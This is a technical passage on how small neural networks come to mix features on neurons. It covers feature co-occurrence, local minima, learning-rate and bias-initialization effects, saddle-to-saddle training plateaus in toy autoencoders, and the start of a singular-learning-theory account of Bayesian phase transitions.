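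Some informal evidence comes from networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions small networks trained to compute the absolute values of sparse inputs, or the logical AND of pairs of true-or-false inputs, with enough neurons to reach zero loss by aligning features with individual neurons. With many training settings, the networks got stuck at a low but nonzero loss, which the post says might only be an optimization problem caused by their small size. Much wider networks consistently reached zero loss, but their neurons still didn't seem monosemantic. This suggests that when a network has enough neurons to separate its features, mixing them doesn't depend on negative activations. However, the post gives no counts and doesn't trace the mixing back to the initial weights, so these neurons may have become mixed in some other way.

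### Features that occur together

The main objection to the experiment is that features never occur together in its training data. The commenter who questioned the L1 penalty also suspected that the result was very sensitive to this choice. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply if each feature were active independently with a probability that wasn't too small, as in the original toy models, and probably to disappear with high enough probabilities and long enough training.

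The respondent defended the assumption as fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together. The respondent expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. The commenter accepted this as a plausible hypothesis but still wished the model had a setting for how often features occur together.

To measure the effect for a single pair, suppose that two features are active independently, each with probability p and always with value 1, and their directions have length 1 and inner product r. If r is positive, each feature shifts the other's output by r whenever it is active, which adds 2pr² to the average squared error. If r is negative, the output ReLU removes this shift when only one feature is active. When both are active, each output is 1 + r instead of 1, so the added error averages 2p²r².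 A negative overlap therefore adds p times as much error as a positive overlap of the same size.

Co-occurrence thus turns a benign collision into a weak version of a malign one. At p = 0.01, the pressure to separate the features is 1% of what it would be if the signs were the same. The commenter is right that this pressure exists, but it is very small for rare features, as stated in the reply. The remaining question is whether such a small pressure eventually separates the features if training continues for long enough.

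### Why a settled collision can survive

The following calculation, which is also not in *Incidental polysemanticity*, suggests that it may not. Suppose a benign collision has settled with feature i at +1 and feature j at −1 on the same neuron, while a second neuron is completely free. Moving feature j to the free neuron would remove the error on inputs that contain both features. Gradient descent has to make this move gradually, so suppose feature j's direction turns toward the free neuron by a small angle θ (in radians). Its two entries then change from (−1, 0) to (−cos θ, sin θ).

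When both features are active, their hidden activations cancel, so the settled network outputs 0 for each and the squared error is 2. After the turn, both outputs are 1 − cos θ and the error is 2cos²θ, which is lower by about 2θ² when θ is small.

The turn also gives feature j an entry of size sin θ, or about θ, on a second neuron. The L1 penalty charges about αθ for this whenever feature j is active. Averaged over all inputs, the loss changes by

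αp sin θ − αp(1 − 2p)(1 − cos θ) − 2p² sin²θ

For small angles, the first term is proportional to θ and the others to θ². However weak the penalty, the first term is larger when θ is small enough. The loss therefore rises before it falls, and the collision is a local minimum even though separating the features would give a lower loss. With α = 0.05, the exact formula gives:

| Probability p | Loss is highest at | Height of the barrier | Loss is below its starting value after | Total fall after a 90° turn |
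|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5° | 0.00028 | 13° | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 31° | 0.00013 | 66° | 0.00019 |

At p = 0.1, the barrier is tiny compared with the eventual gain, and a disturbance that turned feature j's direction by about 7° would get past it. At p = 0.01, the direction would have to turn by about 31° before gradient descent started to help, and the gain would be very small.

The calculation keeps both directions at length 1. If their lengths can change, training makes one direction slightly longer and the other slightly shorter, by about p/4 each when p is small. Their activations no longer fully cancel, so the longer direction leaves a weak signal when both features are active. This lowers the loss a little but doesn't separate the features. The unequal lengths also reduce the benefit of a small turn from about 2θ² to about θ², because the output for the shorter feature stays at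 zero until the turn is large enough. The penalty still grows in proportion to θ, so the adjusted collision is also a local minimum.

The random order of the training examples wouldn't start the turn either. If every feature has a weight of exactly zero on the free neuron, the neuron's activation is zero for every input, and it contributes nothing to any output. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the neuron's weights is then zero on every example, including those that contain both features. Noise added to the weights or activations could start the turn. Without it, training for longer doesn't help, which contradicts part of the commenter's prediction.

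This applies only to collisions that have already settled, not to how often they form when features occur together. Early in training, both features still have nonzero entries on many neurons, and the pressure from co-occurrence can change which entries remain nonzero. This pressure is of order p relative to the force that makes a feature's own entries grow, and it acts for a time of about 1/α before each feature is down to one neuron. Roughly, co-occurrence could prevent many collisions if p is larger than α, but few if p is much smaller. This order-of-magnitude estimate is for one pair and ignores all the other features that may be active at the same time.

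### Evidence on co-occurrence from other models

Elhage and colleagues varied how often features are active, but in a network with fewer neurons than features. With ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons, making the features rarer shifted the neurons from monosemantic to polysemantic. When each feature was active on between 5% and 8% of inputs, the network represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, it represented all ten, each with a different pair of neurons, using every possible pair. Co-occurrence therefore works against mixing, as the commenter expected. But the experiment shows this only for mixing that lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Mixing that arises by chance in a wide network, where each feature could have its own neuron, might respond differently.

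*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders results from features occurring together, whereas earlier work attributed it to correlation. In this account, polysemanticity depends on the probability that two features are both active, which can be high even if they are statistically independent. The paper attributes the mixing to the need to keep reconstruction error low while limiting how much information the code uses.

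The tied autoencoder has a weak incentive of the same kind. When both members of an antipodal pair are active, their hidden activations cancel and the L1 penalty is zero, whereas two features on separate neurons would incur a penalty of 2α. At α = 0.05, sharing a neuron lowers the penalty on such an input by 0.1 but causes a reconstruction error of 2, so the incentive to separate is much stronger. A sparse autoencoder has a different objective and can balance the penalty against reconstruction error differently, so its behaviour is a poor guide to the tied autoencoder's.

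The experiment the commenter asked for is still needed. It would keep F, m and α fixed, with m larger than F, raise p from near zero, and count how many neurons still end up with two features.

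## Equally good solutions with different amounts of mixing

A settled collision is one of many local minima. A minimum's basin is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. When a network has several minima on a task, the initial weights and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) determine which one training reaches.

The tied autoencoder without biases can have two basins with only two features and a single hidden neuron. In this example, each feature equals 1 with probability p = 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and a and b are the features' weights on the neuron. One minimum is the antipodal pair, with a close to 1 and b close to −1, which has a loss of about 0.005. Another is a = b = 1/√2, where the network outputs ½ for both features when only one is present, and the loss is p(1 − p), or 0.0475. Tom McGrath found this second kind of solution in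 his comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, who replied that they hadn't realised it could occur without correlated features.

If a and b start with opposite signs, gradient descent leads to the antipodal pair, except when one of them starts very close to zero. If they start with the same sign, it leads to the other minimum. With random signs, about half of all runs end at a solution whose loss is almost ten times higher.

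The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* uses "path dependence" for a model's sensitivity to the details of its training. It splits the idea into several questions: whether runs with different random seeds, and so different initial weights and training examples, end up different, whether small changes to the training setup matter, and whether early interventions have lasting effects. The post suggests that the answers are correlated but acknowledges that it has no proof. Experiments on toy models have mostly tested one of these questions at a time.

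### Same loss, different neurons

In the two-feature example, one minimum is clearly worse. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn et al.) found minima with nearly the same loss but very different amounts of mixing.

In their main task, a fixed random matrix compresses F = 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the features from those numbers. Each feature is present with probability p = 1/64, at a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so an input contains eight features on average. The network has a linear layer with biases, m = 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, and a second linear layer without biases. It therefore has two neurons for every feature, and the ReLU gives the hidden layer a privileged basis. Only the input has fewer dimensions than features, so the feature directions overlap there, and training can't move them.

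To measure mixing, they present each feature alone at full strength and record how strongly each neuron responds. If h_k(i) is the activation of neuron k for feature i, its monosemanticity is

M_k = max_i h_k(i) / Σ_i h_k(i)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator for neurons that never fire. The score is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single feature, ½ for one that responds equally to two, and 1/512 for one that responds equally to all of them. They count a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. This is strict, since a neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.002 for another already fails. They call the cut-off arbitrary, but the scores in a trained network have a sharp spike at 1, so most of the count doesn't depend on it.

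They then trained networks that differed only in their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The networks reached the same loss. Every batch contained newly generated examples, so overfitting can't have hidden a difference. But the networks trained at low learning rates had many polysemantic neurons, most of which fired for most of the 512 features. Higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had a single monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. In total, 513 neurons were monosemantic, about half of the layer. Some of the other neurons had such small weights that they contributed little to the output.

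A second neuron for the same feature can improve the estimate of that feature. A weak signal may be interference from other features, so a good estimate stays at zero until the signal is strong enough. One ReLU neuron can bend its output only once, at this cut-off. A second neuron lets the output bend again and follow strong signals more accurately.

The losses were not exactly the same, since one summary in the paper reports a slightly lower loss for networks with higher learning rates. Starting the biases negative instead of at zero also makes networks more monosemantic, and the paper compares the losses of these two kinds of network across a range of widths. Up to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse at 256, 384 and 512 neurons, and better with more than 512. Jermyn and his coauthors take this as weak support for the capacity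 account. If that account is right, the networks trained at low learning rates had enough neurons to avoid mixing, but training left them mixed.

It is less certain that the mixed and unmixed solutions lie in separate basins. They could instead lie along one flat valley in the loss. Jermyn and colleagues argue that in that case the number of monosemantic neurons should keep drifting after the loss levels off. They saw little drift when features were equally frequent. When some features were much rarer than others, the number kept rising, which they attribute to the network still learning the rare ones. They describe their belief in separate basins as weak. They didn't search for a path of constant loss between two trained networks, which would be a direct test.

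### Starting the biases below zero

The monosemantic neurons in these networks had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This is largely due to the geometry of the input. A neuron with zero bias fires for every feature whose direction is less than 90 degrees from its weight vector, typically about half of them. With 512 random directions in 64 dimensions, it is practically impossible to find a weight vector within 90 degrees of only one.

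A negative bias sets a minimum that a neuron's input must exceed before the neuron responds. Suppose that all the feature directions have length 1 and that a neuron's weight vector points exactly along one of them. That feature gives the neuron an input of 1. The other 511 typically give it about 0.125, positive or negative, and the largest of these inputs is a little under 0.4. A bias of −0.4 would therefore stop the neuron from responding to any of the other features on its own. This matches a trained network fairly well, since its monosemantic neurons began to respond once their feature's strength reached about 0.4. However, two features that each give the neuron an input of 0.3 would still activate it together, and the score misses this because it tests features one at a time.

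Jermyn and colleagues based their intervention on this pattern. Before training, they subtract 1 from the biases' usual small random values. The inputs to the hidden neurons are typically about √p, or 0.125, in size, too small to offset the biases, so at first no neuron fires. Every gradient is then zero and training can't start, so they apply weight decay to the biases alone, which moves each bias a little closer to zero at every step. Eventually some neurons fire on the inputs that activate them most, and gradient descent can start training the network while the biases are still negative. They switch the decay off for the second half of training, so the network ends at a minimum of the original loss.

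With this change, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tried, including very low ones, with loss comparable to the earlier networks'. The exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√p. In that range, 30–50% of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature, and the number dropped quickly when the biases started closer to zero. The effect lasted after the decay stopped, as expected if the early intervention had moved the network into a different basin.

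### Mixing that the negative start leaves behind

The method worked less well on a harder task, in which features could be negative as well as positive and the network had to output their absolute values. The network had 2,048 neurons, enough to give each feature two for its positive values and two for its negative values. Although the biases started at −1, several networks stayed largely polysemantic. Higher learning rates and slower weight decay helped. Jermyn et al. suspect that this task takes longer to learn, so fast decay moves the biases out of the useful range too early.

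The more monosemantic networks also had lower losses on this task, whereas in the experiment with 256 features, sharing a neuron did not increase the loss. Here, several features usually occur together, and some networks still ended up mixed even though the same architecture could reach a lower loss with less mixing and training continued well past the point where the loss levelled off. Because the differences came from the learning rate and the decay rate, they are evidence that the training procedure can cause mixing, but they provide little evidence about the role of chance at initialization.

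Even the most monosemantic networks on the original task kept some polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions. Networks with 64 input dimensions had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases at every learning rate. Those with 32 dimensions had 33, and those with 128 had 130.

Together, these neurons compute an almost linear function of the input, which adds roughly 9–16% of a feature's strength to its output. This improves the estimate because even a faint signal has some chance of being real, so the best guess is slightly above zero. A linear function of 64 numbers needs only about 64 neurons, and nobody has explained why the band has one or two more. The neurons' positive biases stop the ReLU from making their individual axes matter, so it makes sense that they don't specialise. Neither a shortage of neurons nor chance in the initial weights explains this mixing, because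 the layer has plenty of spare neurons and the size of the band is too regular.

The method also depends on sparse inputs. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall when an input contained more than about 16 of the 512 features on average, then declined gradually until almost none were left at 128.

### Ten thousand features and ten seeds

Results from much larger toy models look more orderly. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the original tied autoencoder with up to 65,536 features. Its main example has F = 10,000 equally important features, of which E = 50 are active on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The paper varied the number of hidden dimensions m, keeping it below F.

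At small widths, the features split into two groups. Those in one group had directions of similar length, while the directions of the rest had shrunk almost to zero, although nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width every feature had a direction of about the same length. To count represented features, the paper uses

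R = (Σ_i ‖w_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖w_i‖⁴

which equals k when k directions have the same length and the rest are zero. The share R/F rises continuously to 1. R was larger than m even in the narrow networks, so their represented features were already in superposition.

The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature adds about (4/3)p to the loss, whatever the width. Representing it exposes it to interference from the other active features, which in large networks costs roughly

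(2/3) p · (E/m) · ln(F/E)

and becomes cheaper as m grows. An added feature also interferes with all the features that are already there, which doubles its effective cost. Setting twice this expression equal to (4/3)p gives a critical width of E ln(F/E), or about 265 in the main example. This is only an approximation for very large networks, but it is of the right order, since the trained networks represented every feature by a width of 350. Beyond the critical width, the loss falls roughly as 1/m.

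Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with 10 random seeds. The standard deviations of the loss and of the share R/F were too small to see on their plots, and they used a single seed for most of the other experiments. The spread in R/F grew only slightly below the critical width. If chance at initialization matters, one might expect the runs to differ more.

### Which features, and on which neurons

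The total number of represented features can be stable across seeds even if chance largely determines which features are represented. All the features have the same statistics, and their initial weights come from the same distribution, so each feature is equally likely to be represented. If a narrow network represents 4,000 of the 10,000 features, each has a 40% chance, and two runs with independent seeds would have only 1,600 represented features in common on average. The represented features must therefore vary from seed to seed whenever the network drops some of them. This follows from the symmetry of the setup, and Guo and his coauthors did not compare which features each run represented.

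The number of collisions also varies little between runs, but different features collide each time. When 256 features settle at random on 256 neurons, an average of 64 neurons are mixed, with a standard deviation of only 4 between runs. Two particular features have a 1 in 511 chance of sharing a neuron, so if the feature for dogs shares a neuron with another feature in one run, it will usually share one with a different feature, or with none, in the next.

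The two studies also varied different things: Guo and his coauthors varied the seed under one learning-rate schedule, while Jermyn and colleagues varied the learning rate and the starting biases. Jermyn and colleagues don't report how much the number of monosemantic neurons varies between seeds when everything else is fixed. A total can be stable across seeds and still change a lot with the training procedure. The larger models have no privileged basis, so their loss and R/F contain no information about mixed neurons. Neither study followed individual features from their initial weights to their final places.

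Training can change how a network encodes its features without changing which features it learns. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared steady training with grokking, in which a network overfits for a long time and then suddenly begins to generalise. On both of the paper's tasks, including modular addition, networks trained in these two ways learned the same features but encoded them differently.

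A small experiment comes closer to tracking the features themselves. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of tied autoencoders from different seeds, with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden ReLU neurons. The two networks in a pair shared fewer represented features when they were narrow. With 32 neurons, both represented nearly all 64 features.

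They then compared how the features that both networks represented were distributed over the neurons. Each neuron in one network could match any neuron in the other, so reordering the neurons would not have counted as a difference. Almost every neuron's correlation with its best match was still below 0.5, so the networks had grouped the same features differently. The experiment used only one pair of networks per width. The networks also always had fewer neurons than features, so some features had to share neurons, and the seed affected only which ones ended up together.

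## Plateaus and sudden drops during training

The loss of a toy model often stays almost flat for a long stretch of training and then drops suddenly. The feature directions barely move during this plateau and rearrange at the drop. Training can also end on a plateau, which may leave the network in a suboptimal arrangement.

Elhage and colleagues mostly studied fully trained networks, but they also briefly looked at how the capacity of each feature changed while they trained a tied autoencoder with many equally important features. Some features jumped from one capacity to another, and some swapped places, before all of them ended up in antipodal pairs. The loss dropped at the same moments as the jumps, very slightly at the first and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

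They also trained a network with three hidden dimensions on six features, split into two groups of three. The features within each group were always active together. Training went through distinct stages, each corresponding to a change in the geometry of the feature directions and a distinct section of the loss curve. The network first found a linear solution, based on the directions along which the inputs vary most, and only later a nonlinear one. In the final arrangement, the six feature directions pointed to the corners of an octahedron, and each pair of opposite corners had one feature from each group. Different runs reached this arrangement by different routes, presumably depending on which arrangement the network was closest to when an earlier stage ended.

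### Why gradient descent stalls

The steps of gradient descent are proportional to the gradient, so training slows down near any critical point, where the gradient is zero. At a saddle, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Let z be the network's distance from the saddle along a falling direction, where the loss is about L₀ − ½cz². Gradient descent then changes z at the rate cz, which gives

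z(t) = z₀eᶜᵗ

A network that starts at z₀ = 0.001 reaches z = 1 at t = 6.9/c. It takes two thirds of that time to reach z = 0.1, and by then the loss has fallen only 1% as far as it will by z = 1. The loss curve therefore looks flat for a long time, although the network is moving away from the saddle at a steady exponential rate.

Researchers know this behaviour best from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. They compute only linear functions, but multiplying the weights of different layers creates saddles. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work and traces the term "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics to a 2021 paper by Jacot and colleagues. Under some conditions, every local minimum of a deep linear network is also a global minimum. Training can then stall only near saddles, and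 it passes from one to the next until it reaches the best solution, learning the strongest components of the data first.

The tied autoencoder without its ReLU gives a simple example. Suppose each feature has its own neuron, with weight w, and appears with relative frequency p. The weight then grows at the rate p(1 − w²)w, and the network reproduces the feature at w² times its true strength. If w starts at 0.01, a feature with p = 1 reaches 10% of its true strength at t = 3.5 and 90% at t = 5.7. A feature that appears half as often takes twice as long, reaching these levels at t = 7.0 and t = 11.4. The network has hardly begun to learn the second feature when it finishes learning the first, although neither feature affects the other. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau before each.

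### Six features in two dimensions

The ReLU makes the saddles and minima harder to find, but Chen and colleagues largely solved the case of the tied autoencoder with biases, F = 6 features and m = 2 hidden dimensions. In their setup, each input has exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Two dimensions can represent only four features without error, so the network never has enough capacity to represent all six features exactly. The model also has no privileged basis, so these experiments can't show whether neurons become polysemantic by chance.

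Chen and colleagues could calculate the average loss exactly because each input has only one active feature. The loss is the sum of the error in each feature's own output and the errors from features leaking into other outputs. Suppose the direction of feature j has a positive inner product r with the direction of feature i, and output i has a negative bias b. Feature j leaks through the ReLU into output i only when it is strong enough. Averaged over inputs where feature j is active, the squared error from this leak is (r + b)³/(3r), or zero if r is smaller than −b. The formula for the loss changes with which outputs are active, but the loss depends only on the lengths of the directions, the angles between them and the biases.

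Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of this loss. In a k-gon, k feature directions have equal length and equal angles between neighbours, and the remaining features have no direction.

| Arrangement | Length of each direction | Bias of each represented feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 0.11111 |
| 5-gon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.06874 |
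| 5-gon with one positive bias | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.04819 |

Ignoring a feature adds 1/18, about 0.056, to the loss. The 4-gon represents four features perfectly and ignores two. The 5-gon ignores only one, and its other five features add just 0.013 to the loss. The 6-gon represents every feature, but none of them perfectly. Its directions are only 60 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces an output of 0.25 for each of its two neighbours. The negative biases keep these unwanted outputs small, but they also set a feature's own output to zero when its strength is below 0.35.

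The polygons have two kinds of variants. First, an unused feature can have a positive bias of 1/12, its average value over all inputs. The network then outputs this average instead of zero, which lowers the loss by about 0.007. Second, a feature at a corner of a 4-gon can have such a large negative bias that its output is always zero. Chen and colleagues call such a feature dead, and it adds as much to the loss as an ignored feature. They write a plus sign for each positive bias and a minus sign for each dead feature, so 4⁺⁺⁻ is a 4-gon with two positive biases and one dead feature. With six features, the polygons and their variants give 18 families of critical points, though Chen and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

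### The training runs

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues started each run at a 4-gon with added random noise of standard deviation 0.01. They trained on n = 1,000 samples in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps. They chose this start to make transitions visible, because it takes the network past high-loss critical points early in training. Even so, only about a quarter of the runs from 30 random seeds had a transition.

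In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 400 other starting points from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, given only 100 samples. They then trained each network on 1,000 samples for 5,000 passes. The loss curves again had plateaus at the loss values of the catalogued critical points. This is better evidence that the polygons matter for training, because the researchers had not deliberately started these networks at a polygon.

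But the posterior favours settings that already fit the data to some extent, so these weren't ordinary random starts either. The LessWrong post *growth and form in a toy model of superposition*, which explains the results in plainer terms, claims that training always reaches a plateau at a known k-gon, wherever it starts. The experiments used only two special kinds of starting point, so they don't support a claim that broad, and they don't show how often a network with small random initial weights would stall.

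In every transition Chen and colleagues observed, the loss fell while their estimate of the local learning coefficient rose, where the coefficient measures a solution's complexity.

### From three represented features to five

The run animated in the post went from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ and then to the 5-gon. On the first plateau, four feature directions form a cross, but one of those four features is dead. The other two features have no direction, and the network always outputs 1/12 for each of them. It therefore represents only three of the six features, and its loss is 0.153.

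Chen and colleagues don't explain in detail how the network leaves this plateau, but we can work out a likely mechanism from their formula. The constant output for feature 5 is an error whenever another feature is active. Giving feature 5 a small direction would lower this output when some of the other features are active and raise it when others are. These effects cancel if the other directions sum to zero, which happens here only if the dead direction has a length of exactly 1. But the dead direction can shrink without changing the loss, and once it has, the sum points up and gradient descent pushes feature 5 down, into the gap.

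Feature 6 gets the same push, but only one of the two becomes the new fourth arm of the cross, and which one is random. Feature 4 can't return to its old place because its output is always zero, so no training example changes its bias. The network is now at 4⁺, where it represents four features and has a loss of 0.104.

A reader of the post noticed a five-armed shape during this drop. According to a reply, this shape is not a critical point. It would fit the mechanism described here, since the dead arm may remain while the new one grows.

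In the second transition, the remaining feature with a positive bias grows a fifth arm. The angles between neighbouring arms shrink from 90 to 72 degrees, the arms lengthen from 1 to 1.17, the biases fall from 0 to −0.28, and the loss falls to 0.069. According to another reply, the directions and biases change at the same time. The run never stopped at the plain 4-gon, whose loss of 0.111 lies between those of the first two plateaus. According to the post, training often skips critical points in this way, so the order of their losses alone doesn't determine which ones a run visits.

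Another run went from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ to 4⁺⁻ and then to the plain 4-gon. In all the recorded transitions between variants of the 4-gon, the network lost exactly one plus and one minus, as we would expect if an unused feature with a positive bias replaces a dead corner each time. When no such feature is left, the remaining dead corners stay dead. One run went from 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻⁻ and no further, so the network represented only two of its six features, although it had room for four.

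### Why training stops at the pentagon

The 6-gon has the lowest loss, but Chen and colleagues never saw a training run move to it from the 5-gon. They say this transition may be possible but have a low probability at each step.

The loss formula suggests why it is so rare. In the plain 5-gon, the sixth feature has a negative bias and an output of zero for every input. If its direction is zero or short enough, no training example changes its direction or its bias. Small changes to either leave the loss exactly the same, so gradient descent has no nearby downhill direction to follow. Longer training doesn't help, for the same reason that it can't move a settled collision onto a completely unused neuron. If the sixth bias is very close to zero, small movements of the other directions could make the output nonzero again. This may be how some networks got from the 5-gon to 5⁺, a transition that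 Chen and colleagues did observe.

At 5⁺, the sixth feature's output is on, but giving the feature a direction of small length u raises the loss. The network reconstructs the sixth feature better, which lowers the loss by 1.75u², but the other five features leak into its output, which raises the loss by about 3.4u². Both changes are in units of 1/18, the loss from ignoring one feature. The loss therefore has to rise before it can fall to that of the 6-gon.

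For the move from 4⁺ to the 5-gon, the same calculation gives a decrease in loss of 1.75u² and an increase of 3u². Small adjustments to the other directions and biases reduce the initial rise but don't seem to remove it. Several runs still made this move. The formula describes the average over all possible inputs, whereas the networks trained on 1,000 samples in small batches. An uneven sample could have lowered the barrier, or batch noise could have carried the networks over it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

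The saddle-to-saddle account therefore fits the first transition in the animated run better than the second. It also doesn't explain why training stops at the 5-gon. A deep linear network can leave every plateau if it has no bad local minima, but here the ReLU can switch a feature off permanently. The number of features the network represents then depends on its initialization and which outputs stayed on, as well as on the space in its hidden layer.

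### Learning features one after another or in parallel

In the six-feature network, features gain directions one at a time even though the network is in superposition. A more recent paper, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It found that networks in superposition learn features in parallel, while networks without it learn them one after another.

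Their networks had to reproduce F = 1,024 features of very unequal frequency. Feature i appears with a probability proportional to i⁻ᵃ, and the network has to output it at i⁻ᵇ times its strength, where a and b are constants that the experimenters choose. In the superposition case, the network computes

y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias)

Here W assigns each feature a random unit vector in m < 1,024 dimensions and stays fixed, so training changes only the matrix B and the biases. The comparison network has m = 1,024, the identity matrix as W, no ReLU, and no biases.

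In the comparison network, the error for each feature shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. With a = 1.1, feature 100 appears about 158 times less often than feature 1 and takes about 158 times as long to learn. Adding up the errors gives a total loss that falls roughly as

t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a)

during the middle of training, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only about −0.09. At t = 1,000, the network had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features.

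With superposition, the errors for all features fell together, and the loss fell roughly as 1/t for every combination of a and b tested in the paper. Random directions spread common and rare features over the same hidden dimensions, so each entry of B receives a signal from both. The narrow network has the lower loss only in the middle of training. Its loss eventually levels off above zero, while the full-width network's can keep falling toward zero.

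The networks in this comparison differ in more than width, because only the narrow one has a ReLU and biases. The paper's analysis of superposition without a ReLU or biases helps explain why learning rates become more equal, but it doesn't produce the 1/t law, which appears only when both are present. A full-width network with a ReLU and biases would be a better control. Mixing features across hidden neurons isn't enough by itself to change how they are learned. Without a ReLU or biases, a random rotation in 1,024 dimensions would also mix the features, but gradient descent would still learn them in the same order and at the same speed as with the identity matrix.

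The comparison network also learns features "one after another" in a different sense from a deep linear network. It trains only one matrix, so its loss is bowl-shaped, with no saddles. Every feature starts improving at the first step, and the rare ones improve slowly. In the paper's equations, no feature has to be learned before another can improve, although the paper describes the later features as effectively frozen until the network has learned the earlier ones. The features' frequencies determine the order, and the loss curve has no plateaus or sudden drops between features.

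The parallel learning is consistent with the stepwise learning in the six-feature network because the two experiments cover different parts of the process. With a fixed W, every feature has a full-length direction from the start, and the network only has to learn how to read it. In the six-feature network, the directions have to form during training, and the plateaus come from features that have no direction yet or whose outputs are off. All six features are equally frequent, so differences in frequency can't explain the order in which they gain directions.

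In an additional experiment closer to the six-feature case, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* trained W together with B, for a = 1.1 and b = 0. The loss still fell roughly as 1/t, with exponents between −0.99 and −1.08, and was only slightly lower than with fixed directions. The trained directions started at random rather than near a k-gon, and the paper reports only the total loss for these runs. A smooth total could still hide many small jumps by individual features, as Elhage and colleagues suspected for larger models. Separate loss curves for each feature would show whether such jumps occur.

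## How a Bayesian posterior changes its preferred arrangement as data grow

In Chen and colleagues' runs, gradient descent never moved a network from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has the lower loss. Bayesian learning can't get stuck this way because it updates the probability of every region of parameter space as data arrive, rather than following a path through that space. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, predicts that the 5-gon has most of the probability when data are scarce and that the 6-gon has most of it when there are more data. It also gives a rough estimate of when this change happens.

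### Posterior, marginal likelihood and free energy

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameter settings that the researcher chooses before seeing any data. Here w stands for all the weights and biases together. Each setting assigns some probability to the observed data. Multiplying the prior by this probability, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior:

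p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w))

L_n(w) is the average negative log probability that w assigns to the n training samples. If we model each sample as the network's output plus normally distributed noise, L_n(w) is the average squared error times a constant, plus another constant independent of w.

Small differences in loss add up over many samples. If two settings have the same prior density and their losses differ by 0.02, the one with the lower loss has about 7 times the other's posterior density after 100 samples and almost 500 million times after 1,000.

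The density at a single point isn't enough to compare two arrangements, though. The probability of a region depends on both its density and its volume, so an arrangement with a slightly higher loss can still hold more probability if many more of the settings around it are nearly as good. To account for both, we integrate:

Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw

This is the marginal likelihood. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as the probability that the model assigns to the sample before anyone has chosen a parameter. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. (F_n always has a subscript and is unrelated to F, the number of features.)

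Integrating over only one region gives that region's local free energy, F_n, and the region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F_n). A region whose free energy is lower by 3 has about 20 times the probability. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that with larger gaps, the region with the lowest free energy dominates and the others contribute exponentially little.

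### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

Classical statistics has a simple way to estimate the volume, but it works only for regular models. *Patterning* (2026) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, meaning that every small change of the parameters has a first-order effect on the distribution. All other models are singular.

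The tied autoencoder fails both conditions. Rotating all its feature directions together leaves the outputs unchanged, and so does slightly changing the bias of an output that is always zero. Larger networks are singular for similar reasons. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the network's outputs.

We can measure the room around a solution by the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum. If the loss rises as z² along one direction, these settings satisfy |z| < √ε, so their width is proportional to ε^½. With d such directions, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). If the loss rises only as z⁴, the width is proportional to ε^¼, which shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. If the loss is exactly flat along a direction, the width doesn't shrink at all.

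The local learning coefficient λ is the exponent in this relationship:

volume ∝ ε^λ

An ordinary quadratic direction contributes ½ to λ, a flat direction contributes 0, and a z⁴ direction contributes ¼. We can't always add up contributions one direction at a time. For example, the loss z₁²z₂² is zero along both axes, and the volume near the origin shrinks as √ε times a factor of roughly log(1/ε), so λ is ½. A separate number, the multiplicity, accounts for the extra logarithm.

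The posterior density falls by a factor of exp(−nε) when the loss rises by ε. After n samples, the settings that still matter are therefore those within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. Adding the loss at the minimum gives the formula for comparing regions:

F_n ≈ nL + λ log n + c

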